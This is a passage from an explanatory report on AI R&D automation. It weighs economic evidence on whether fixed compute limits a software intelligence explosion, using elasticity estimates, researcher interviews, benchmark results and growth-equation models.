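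Labs may also have found methods that favour large scale because they were looking for them, an explanation that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises. Labs expected to have far more chips each year, so they had good reason to prefer methods that would become more useful as their compute grew. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might concentrate on methods that help at the size they can already train. If few such methods are left to find, better algorithms would bring only limited gains until the lab had more compute.

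Some discoveries from tiny models have carried over to very large ones. METR (2026) examined public efforts by people and agents to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as quickly as possible on eight H100s. These efforts helped establish Muon, a human-developed rule for adjusting parameters during training, which developers later used to train the Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. METR warns that the public record leaves out failed ideas, so Muon shows that transfer is possible but not how often it happens. Agents' contributions are even harder to judge, because the ideas may already have been in their training data.

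### What five lab researchers expected

Forethought, a research organisation, asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about a hypothetical company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies who had the same skills and thought 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, but its supply of chips for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

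The researchers estimated that AI progress would become two to 20 times faster. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so extra labour wouldn't bring enormous gains.

Researchers disagreed about how much more a lab could learn from the same chips. One thought that people were already good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limited how much better anyone could get. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case better choices could help a lot. They also disagreed about management. Labs already work hard to keep their chips busy, but one researcher thought that a company of mostly AI workers might avoid the poor communication and doubtful projects that waste chip time in human organisations.

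They expected the clearest gains in small experiments. Writing the code for these often takes longer than running them, so faster coding would allow many more. Large experiments would gain less, since labs have usually found most of the bugs at smaller sizes.

The sample was small, with five people from the interviewers' own networks, and Forethought thinks they probably expected faster progress than most AI researchers do. The interviews were in March 2024, before agents did much research, so the participants were guessing about an unfamiliar situation. The scenario was also generous in assuming that the company had chips to run the copies on top of its normal stock. A real lab might have to take those chips from its experiments.

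### Getting more from the same chips

Choosing better ideas saves the most tests when good ideas are rare. If one idea in 100 works, a lab that picks at random runs an average of 100 tests per success. If agents use the literature and the lab's past results to raise the rate to one in 20, the lab gets five times as many successes from the same chips. This requires good research judgment, which has been agents' weakest area.

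Stopping bad runs early needs less judgment. Suppose a lab can recognise nine runs out of ten as failures after a tenth of the training. The average run then uses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of the compute of a full run, so the lab can start about five times as many. The lab risks stopping methods that look poor at first but would overtake the alternative later. One example is saving the hardest documents for the end of training, since the benefit can't appear until then.

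Agents could also prevent wasted runs. One of Forethought's researchers thought the gain would be significant if every experiment avoided subtle mistakes, such as a badly chosen question that nobody notices until the results come in. Reinforcement learning would benefit more than most areas because its experiments tend to have more bugs.

When training takes less compute, so does testing an improvement. If better methods let a lab reach the same loss with a sixth of the compute, it can do six times as many runs to that level. But labs also use efficiency gains to build better models, and the tests have to get larger too. A lab that wants its last test to use 1% of the final run's compute will need ten times as much compute for that test when the final run becomes ten times as large.

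Some improvements can be tested without a training run. FlashAttention speeds up one of the main calculations in a Transformer without changing the number of operations in training. Engineers can check such a change in minutes by comparing its speed and output with those of the old code. Better prompts and software around a model need only an evaluation. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, uses relatively little compute. One of Forethought's researchers thought that a shortage of talent limits it more than a shortage of chips.

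These improvements, which take little compute to test, can free compute for tests that need much more. If about 870,000 of OpenAI's H100-equivalents were running models and demand stayed the same, the 15% gain in token generation that OpenAI reported would free about 113,000 of them, enough for nearly 12 million one-billion-parameter runs a year.

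## Whether more thinking can replace more experiments

Thinking can save compute when it leads researchers to stop a bad run early, catch a bug before launch or pick a better idea. If agents can continue to find such savings, a lab with a fixed number of chips can keep speeding up its research by adding agents. If the savings run out, the extra agents will mostly wait for experiments to finish. The outcome depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute, which nobody has measured well.

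### The formula and its ceiling

Economists usually write the trade-off as

Y = [a K^p + (1 − a) L^p]^(1/p)

K is experiment compute, L is research labour from people and agents, and Y is the resulting pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 3 means three times today's pace. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiment compute matters relative to labour. The parameter *p* determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), and economists call the inputs complements if it is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

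Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If *p* is negative, L^p shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a^(1/p). With *a* = 0.5 and *p* = −0.2, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32. The lab could never exceed 32 times today's pace, however many agents it added. If *p* is zero or more, Y has no upper limit.

| p | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
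|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

The rows are fairly close together with ten times the labour, but differ by a factor of more than 100 with 1,000 times the labour. A lab early in automation therefore might not be able to tell which row describes it.

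The ceilings in the table are sensitive to the assumption that *a* = 0.5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if a lab spends its money well, each input's share of research spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. At today's starting point, *a* is therefore the share of spending that goes to experiments. Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's spending in 2025 suggest that *a* is somewhat above one half. If *a* were two thirds, the ceiling would be 7.6 instead of 32 at *p* = −0.2, and 2.25 instead of 4 at *p* = −0.5.

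### Dividing one stock of chips

So far, K has stayed fixed while labour grew, but in a real lab, agents and experiments share the same chips. The lab makes the most progress when it would gain nothing by moving one more chip from agents to experiments, or from experiments to agents.

Let *s* be the share of research chips that run agents, with the rest running tests. Suppose the lab starts from the best split, and then cheaper inference lets each chip run *g* times as many agents of the same ability. Setting the gains from the last chip in each use equal gives a new best split:

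s ÷ (1 − s) = ((1 − a) ÷ a) × g^(elasticity − 1)

When the elasticity is 1, the last factor is 1 and the split of chips between agents and tests doesn't change. As agents get cheaper, they should get a smaller share of the chips if the elasticity is below 1, because tests have become the scarce input, and a larger share if it is above 1.

On the earlier rough estimates, OpenAI uses about 24,000 H100-equivalents to run research agents and about 790,000 for other research work. If it split the total equally between the two uses, and agents needed as much compute as they do now, it could run about 97 agent-workdays per researcher per day, assuming 2,000 researchers. The table starts from that equal split but assumes agents need a hundredth as much compute.

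| Elasticity | Agents' best share of chips | Agent-to-human ratio | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 1,800 to 1 | 3.3 times |
| 0.67 | 18% | 3,400 to 1 | 4.5 times |
| 0.83 | 32% | 6,100 to 1 | 6.5 times |
| 1 | 50% | 9,700 to 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 99% | 19,000 to 1 | 50 times |

The best ratio rises greatly in every row, even where agents' share of the chips falls. But a lab with 1,800 agents per researcher might progress only about three times as fast as before. This exceeds the ceiling of 2 in the earlier table because the lab has moved most of the agents' chips to tests. The calculation assumes, in agents' favor, that they can do every kind of research work and need no human attention.

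OpenAI's agents use about 3% of these chips. If OpenAI has judged the split well, the rule about spending shares implies that doubling the number of agents would raise its research output by only about 2%. But the company may be limiting the number of agents because people can't supervise more, in which case we can't infer much from the split about the value of tests.

The trend is just as hard to interpret. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Agents improved during those months, and the formula predicts that better agents will get a larger share when the elasticity is above 1. A simpler explanation is that agents had just become able to do work that only people could do before. Estimating the elasticity requires a period in which prices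 changed but the kind of work stayed roughly the same.

### What ten years of spending suggest

The decade before agents became useful is closer to such a period. Computing got much cheaper but researchers did not, and every lab had to choose how much computing to buy and how many researchers to hire. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used those choices to estimate the elasticity.

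They assume that a lab buys the cheapest mix of staff and computing that will do the research it wants. The formula then implies

ln(K ÷ H) = elasticity × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

where H is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of computing. Suppose computing becomes half as expensive relative to wages. At an elasticity of 2, the lab will use four times as much computing per employee. At 1, it will use twice as much, and its spending on each will stay in the same proportion. At zero, it will use the same amount as before.

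The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI and computing prices from the cost of renting chips. They found reliable wage data in financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, they used sources such as job postings and salary websites.

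In the baseline version, all experiment compute counts alike, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58. As compute got cheaper, labs increased their compute per employee by proportionally more than prices fell, as they would if compute and labour were good substitutes.

The other version uses the number of tests instead of the amount of computing. It assumes that a useful test has to be a certain fraction of the size of a frontier training run, so tests must grow as models do. The evidence described earlier that some improvements only show their value at large scale gives this assumption some support. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour and tests are useful only in fixed proportions.

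The two versions give different results because they define the price of an experiment differently. If the price of computing falls to a tenth while frontier runs become 1,000 times as large, a test of fixed size costs a tenth as much, but a test that uses 1% of a frontier run costs 100 times as much. If experiments are a fixed size, labs put more of their money into them as they got cheaper. If experiments grow with frontier runs, labs kept paying for them as they got more expensive relative to staff, which suggests that labs couldn't do without them.

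With the stock of chips fixed, frontier runs couldn't keep growing this way, so tests would stop needing more compute. But at an elasticity near zero, extra agents would still add nothing. In Whitfill and Wu's model, any elasticity below 1 rules out a software intelligence explosion. The only exception is if each discovery makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

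All of this rests on 27 observations, each for one company in one year, though the date ranges in the paper add up to only 25. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Data or method | Observations | Elasticity, all computing counts alike | Elasticity, tests grow with frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
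| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but one of the baseline elasticities is 0.89. Below 1, computing and labour are complements, though at 0.89 only weak ones, and the pace has a ceiling of a little over 300 times today's. The estimate from 2020 onwards is above 1, but its margin of error includes 1. The baseline result therefore depends a good deal on the early years and on how one prices a chip.

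The frontier version looks steadier, but largely because of how Whitfill and Wu built it. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of each company's training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of near-frontier tests never changed. Because the calculation already adjusts for training compute, the assumption also makes research compute cancel out. The result then depends only on whether headcount changed with the relative price of computing, at a given level of training compute. It hardly did, so the estimated elasticity is near zero.

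The one-third figure is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so other research may have used about nine times as much compute as final training, rather than a third as much. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

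Whitfill and Wu note that if only the amount of computing mattered, adjusting for the size of frontier runs shouldn't have changed the result, but the adjustment changed it completely. That is a fair reason to doubt the baseline, but it doesn't make −0.10 a good estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write a year later, calls their findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on a compute bottleneck as mixed.

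### The case for a low ceiling

Economists lack good data on AI research, so they have borrowed estimates from other industries. In most industries they have studied, labour and machinery are complements, so hiring twice as many workers for a factory with the same machines doesn't double its output. Epoch AI applied this argument to AI using the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity in US manufacturing. That corresponds to a *p* of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Epoch AI concluded that progress from software alone would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

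Models of AI-driven growth use similar numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds values between 0.5 and 0.67 in earlier models and adopts 0.61, which would imply a ceiling of about three. But Tadepalli applies the number to the trade-off between different research tasks and does not model experiment compute.

Another, less formal argument is that agents may greatly improve the design of experiments, but eventually there will be little room left for improvement. If each new discovery also takes more tests than the last, progress on a fixed stock of chips will then slow down.

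### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson answered these arguments in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson accepts that compute could limit progress, but thinks it probably won't until late in a software intelligence explosion.

One reply is that estimates from factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists typically observe changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while full automation could multiply research labour by thousands or more. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Most of the estimates also measure what happens soon after a change. Over longer periods, the elasticity looks closer to 1, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking agents might reorganise research in days or weeks instead of decades. That could be true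 of planning and management, but testing whether a new way of doing research works may take many experiments.

Davidson also points out that the factory estimates are about having more workers, while AI research would get smarter and faster ones too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one. This is a good objection to using the manufacturing figures, but it doesn't remove the ceiling, because even unlimited intelligence counts only as more labour in this formula.

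A stronger argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each test needs, so a lab can run more tests on the same chips. Software progress would then increase both thinking and experiments, and the two can grow together even if neither can easily replace the other. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, tests have to scale up as models become more capable, which cancels out the compute saved. But a lab could stop making its models more capable for a while and use the saved compute to run more tests and agents.

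Davidson also argues that near-frontier tests can't have been essential in the past. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such tests that could be run has fallen sharply over ten years, apparently without slowing software progress. This is evidence against an elasticity near zero, but estimates of past software progress differ so widely that a slowdown could easily have gone unnoticed. Labs also hired many more researchers over the same period, which may have made up for some of the decline in tests.

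Davidson's own estimate depends most on an argument about the ceiling. Davidson considers a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, because unlimited agents could save computing in so many ways. With *a* = 0.5, this rules out nearly all the values from other industries and leaves *p* between −0.2 and 0. But with *a* at two thirds, a *p* of −0.2 gives a ceiling of only 7.6 times today's pace, so the same intuition would require a *p* much closer to zero. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can also accept a low ceiling.

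The five lab researchers Forethought interviewed expected a two- to 20-fold gain from 900 times the labour, which offers a partial check on that intuition. With *a* = 0.5, a twofold gain corresponds to a *p* of about −1, which would put the ceiling at two, and a 20-fold gain corresponds to a *p* of about −0.07, which would put it at around 20,000. The researchers' estimates therefore span almost the entire range that economists and Davidson are arguing about.

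Davidson thinks that compute is unlikely to limit the early stages much, because the difference between −0.2 and 0 becomes large only after labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula shows that the difference matters sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, the pace is already 10 times today's at −0.2 and 32 times at 0. Even a tenfold speedup would be extraordinary, though, so Davidson is right that a ceiling of this kind wouldn't prevent a dramatic acceleration.

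Forethought published the argument as a rough research note, with a tentative 10–40% probability that an explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. Davidson defined an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Effective training compute is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

### Measuring the trade-off directly

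Anson Ho, of Epoch AI, and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had learned most of what they could from existing data and should run experiments. Most directly, they propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves the software. They also suggest training models at many sizes, to see how often methods that work in small runs also work in large ones, and measuring the gains from better data and better algorithms separately. Some of these tests would need a frontier-scale training run, which few organisations can afford.

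*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes an experiment in which a lab would give its teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. Since this is expensive, the lab could use agents in place of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Comparing the managers' answers would reveal the elasticity. Suppose a manager expects 1.33 times the progress from doubling the researchers, 1.33 times from doubling the compute, and twice the progress from doubling both. The separate gains multiply to 1.78, which is less than 2, so the inputs are complements. If the product were more than 2, they would be substitutes.

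But the answers would have to be very precise. With *a* = 0.5, doubling the labour raises the pace 1.41-fold if there is no ceiling and 1.40-fold if the ceiling is 32. No manager can judge that difference, and it would be hard to detect in an experiment with a few human teams. With 100 times the labour, the pace rises tenfold without the ceiling and sixfold with it. A lab can increase a team's labour that much by adding agents but not by adding people, so an experiment with agents would be more informative as well as cheaper.

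No frontier lab appears to have published such an experiment. The closest so far is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a set of eight AI research tasks that separates choosing experiments from carrying them out. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a second AI system, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, and the model's thinking is limited only by a 120-hour time limit. Jaffe and Sherburn then compare how much chip time the model and a human expert needed to reach the same score.

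One study tested Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, along with a version that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Chip efficiency rose with the amount of thinking. The version that had to keep thinking used chips 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary model at its highest setting, but the margin of error runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped at all. Its total cost was 53% higher. It also searched the literature more widely, often predicted results in advance and set criteria for abandoning experiments.

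Based on the average costs that Jaffe and Sherburn report, the extra thinking cost roughly $140 per attempt. If the central estimate is right, about 15 more H100-hours would give the same benefit for $38, at their price of $2.50 an hour. A customer who pays list prices would do better to buy the chip time. But if running a model costs a lab only about 15% of the list price, the same thinking costs it about $21, which is cheaper than the chip time. The lab might also pay more than $38 for the thinking in order to finish sooner, since the 15 hours have to run one after another on the same chip.

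Better models saved more chip time than longer thinking did. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as the best human expert on each task to reach the same score, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much. This supports Davidson's point that smarter labour can replace experiments where more of the same labour might not. But since December 2025, models' chip efficiency has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months. Newer models reach an expert's result much sooner, but they don't improve on it much in the remaining time.

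The tasks also favour thinking over testing, because they run on one chip and scoring is quick and reliable. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The experiment held chip time fixed and increased thinking only a little, so it can't show whether further thinking would keep helping. And since none of the tests came near frontier scale, it also can't show whether tests must get larger as models do.

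*PrimeScientist* (2026) found a similar effect under a different limit, a million tokens per task shared between planning attempts and carrying them out. Agents that used more of those tokens for planning made fewer attempts and got comparable or better results.

The most complete way to replace an experiment is to predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the scores. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the highest accuracy that random variation between runs allows. On the current trend, the best models would close 90% of that gap by about October 2030.

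## Whether fully automated research would keep accelerating

Suppose agents do all the research at a lab, from choosing questions to judging results, while the lab's stock of chips stays fixed and the limits on testing are mild. Better software lets the same chips run more agents, or more capable ones, and these improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

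Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model. One agent writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two agents. The two agents achieve the next doubling in a month and a half if it takes three papers, or in three months if it takes six. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows if it takes more than twice as much.

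### The growth equation

Economists describe this race with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, E is the research labour at work, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality rises. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = A^(−b) × E^λ

The number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1 and the research staff stays the same size, doubling software quality halves the growth rate. A lab can then keep growth steady only by adding researchers, as companies in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have had to do.

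The number λ measures the returns to parallel work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

Once agents do all the research, labour no longer depends on hiring. If software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour from the same chips, then E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

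growth rate = c × A^(λ − b)

where c is k^λ. The growth rate now rises with software quality if λ is greater than b. The ratio λ ÷ b is the returns to research effort, r, so the condition for acceleration is r > 1. At exactly 1, progress continues at a constant exponential rate, and below 1 it fades. When growth is steady, r is also the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

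### A loop that accelerates and one that fades

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and b = 1.01, which gives an r of 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace.

For comparison, the last column of the table uses λ = 0.7 and b = 1. Each doubling then takes 23% longer than the one before.

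| Doubling of software quality | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 23.8 |
| All nine | 17 | 41 | 107 |

With an r of 1.39, the lab completes nine doublings in about 17 months. Its software is then 512 times as good and its pace of progress is more than ten times today's, so it makes what is now a year's progress in about five weeks. With an r of 0.7, the lab completes only three doublings in the same 17 months, and its pace falls to a little over half of today's. It keeps improving, but needs almost nine years to complete nine doublings.

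Even if the loop fades, progress could be dramatic at first. Labs achieve the 4.5-month pace with mostly human researchers, and a lab that automated everything would suddenly have far more research labour. Forethought considers a case where the first doubling after full automation takes one month and r is 0.7. Software then improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson think may be similar to the yearly improvement in frontier AI from software and hardware combined. With the same first doubling time but an r of 1.39, the pace would rise tenfold in less than four months.

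While r determines whether progress accelerates, the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and b, so the value of λ matters. The value of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Tadepalli assumes that λ can't exceed 1. If λ were 0.5 and r were still 1.39, a tenfold rise in pace would take 44 months, and software would have to become about 17 million times as good (24 doublings), compared with 512 times in the original example.

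### What past progress implies about r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation, as long as returns to effort are the same whether people or agents supply it. In a period of steady growth, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software quality doubles every eight months and research effort doubles every year, r is 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5.

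Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used this approach in an article that Epoch AI published in November 2025. For each of three fields, they measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers, and took the rate of software progress from earlier studies. They estimated which values of λ and b could explain both. The table shows their results, with 90% intervals, above some older estimates that Forethought collected.

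| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – | Forethought |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Forethought |
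| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 | – | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – | Forethought |

Nearly all the central estimates are above 1, but two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals extend well below it. The language-model estimate is the most relevant to today's labs and the most favourable to acceleration, but even its interval starts only just above 1.

Eth and Davidson adjusted the older estimates by judgment. They thought that including post-training and other improvements might as much as double r, and that new capabilities might double it again. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because labs had always had growing computing power and a software intelligence explosion would have to manage without it. On a logarithmic scale, 1 is the midpoint of that range, so the estimates of r alone don't favour either outcome,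 though Eth and Davidson concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely".

### Why the estimates could be wrong

The number of published authors is a crude measure of research labour. Improvements in one field often come from another. For example, the Transformer uses a type of connection between layers that became popular in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill may miss some of the work behind a field's progress if they define the field too narrowly, or include people who contributed nothing if they define it too broadly. Either mistake distorts the estimate of r only if the people wrongly left out or included grew in number at a different rate from the rest.

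Using lab staff as the measure can lower r substantially. According to Tadepalli's figures, the number of staff at frontier labs has doubled about every ten months since the release of ChatGPT. If language-model software doubled in quality every eight months, as Forethought reports for training efficiency up to 2023, r would be 1.2 instead of 1.89.

Computing power grew throughout the period, which is a more serious problem. Gains that appear mainly at large scale, such as the Transformer's, would run out sooner with a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of labs' research spending. If labour and experiment compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1, increasing labour alone would have only about a third of the effect of increasing both. Dividing their estimates of r by three puts all of them below 1. This reduction would disappear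 if, as software improved, the compute needed for each experiment fell at the same rate.

Most of the estimates measure how much computing a lab needs for pre-training and leave out post-training, which biases them in the other direction. Fine-tuning, better prompts and better software around a model also improve it. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, at least in particular domains. But r depends on how quickly such innovations arrive, and nobody has a good data series on that.

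Even a correct estimate for the past might not hold for long. Software on a fixed number of chips can't improve forever, so r must eventually fall below 1. Forethought sees no reason to expect the limit to be just above human level. It points out that the first agents able to automate research will probably have used far more computing in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests plenty of room for greater efficiency.

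Observing the loop in operation would give better evidence, but an observer would still need time to recognise acceleration. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied a version of the growth equation in which improvements arrive at random moments, and derived how many improvements an ideal observer must see to tell acceleration from steady growth. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ and b, improvements of 10% each and a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 29 improvements. By then, about a year would have passed and software would be 16 times as good. If each improvement were 1%, the observer would need about 129, but these would take seven or eight months. Outsiders would need longer, because they don't see individual improvements.

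### More agents or abler ones

The growth equation treats software quality as a single number and assumes that research labour rises in proportion to it. This is nearly true by definition for gains in inference efficiency, which let the lab run more agents. Chan and colleagues make the same assumption for gains in training efficiency, which make the agents more capable, but call it potentially questionable.

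We can calculate how much the assumption matters using a rule from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. For each feedback loop, multiply the elasticities of its steps, which are the percentage changes that a 1% change produces in the next quantity. Progress accelerates if the total over all loops is more than 1. In the growth equation, software quality affects its own improvement directly, with an elasticity of 1 − b, and through research labour, with an elasticity of λ × *e*. Here *e* is the percentage increase in research labour from 1% better software. The condition is therefore

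(1 − b) + λ*e* > 1

or r > 1 ÷ *e*. With an r of 1.39, *e* has to be more than 0.72, so doubling training efficiency must be worth at least 65% more researchers. It could easily be worth more than that. As Chan and colleagues note, one genius may achieve things that no number of mediocre researchers could. But there are no measurements to show whether a doubling of training efficiency is worth 20% more researchers or 200% more.

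Many models count only the number of agents, so Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls their result a "labour explosion" and not really an intelligence explosion. Ord considers it something of a lower bound, since agents could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

Tadepalli's model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency. In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks, so its total supply of research labour stops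 growing.

Full automation meets the capability condition by assumption, so only the efficiency condition remains in question. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has risen by a factor of about 2.5 a year and lab staff by about 2.4, giving an efficiency return, r, of 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of Tadepalli's simulations, and both returns did in 49%. Tadepalli warns that these percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the input ranges used in the simulations.

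An r of 1.07 would also produce a very slow explosion. If λ is 1, each doubling of software quality takes 96% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace would take more than seven years to rise tenfold. That would require about 51 doublings, or a two-quadrillion-fold improvement in software, and r would probably fall below 1 long before then.

Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency improves, which Tadepalli puts at between 1.5-fold and 7.5-fold a year. If inference efficiency has doubled every 4.5 months, the rate Chan and colleagues use for training, Tadepalli's method gives an r of 2.1 instead of 1.07. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Labs know how much computing their models need for a fixed task each year, so they could narrow this range considerably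 by publishing the figures.

### How long each round takes

In Chan and colleagues' example, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 19 months. Li and colleagues confirm this with an exact solution. They get 16.7 months if the 4.5 months describes the initial growth rate rather than the actual length of the first doubling. Chan and colleagues don't expect infinite progress, and treat this result as a sign that the equation stops working. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population data and calculated that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

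Ord shows that the infinity in the growth equation depends on the unrealistic assumption that each improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In a lab, agents have to find an improvement, test it and build it into a new system before they benefit from it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Software quality can become infinite only if infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If each cycle takes half as long as the last, the total time is finite. But if the cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, and software quality never becomes infinite, however large the improvements are.

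Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers had taken over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no cycle can take less than three months, speed ends up doubling every three months. That is a 16-fold increase each year, but it is ordinary exponential growth.

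A fixed delay in the loop rules out infinite progress but not a software intelligence explosion, because growth can still be faster than exponential if each cycle brings a larger improvement than the last. Li and colleagues found that with a fixed delay and an r above 1, the total number of doublings eventually grows by a factor of r with each delay. If the delay is three months and r is 1.39, a lab that has completed ten doublings would complete about four more in the next three months, compared with 18 months at today's pace. It would complete about five more in the three months after that.

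Long training runs are the most obvious source of delay. They can take three months or more, but in the example the third doubling already takes only 2.6 months. By the ninth doubling, a model finishing a three-month run would have started it with methods only about a fourteenth as efficient as the latest ones.

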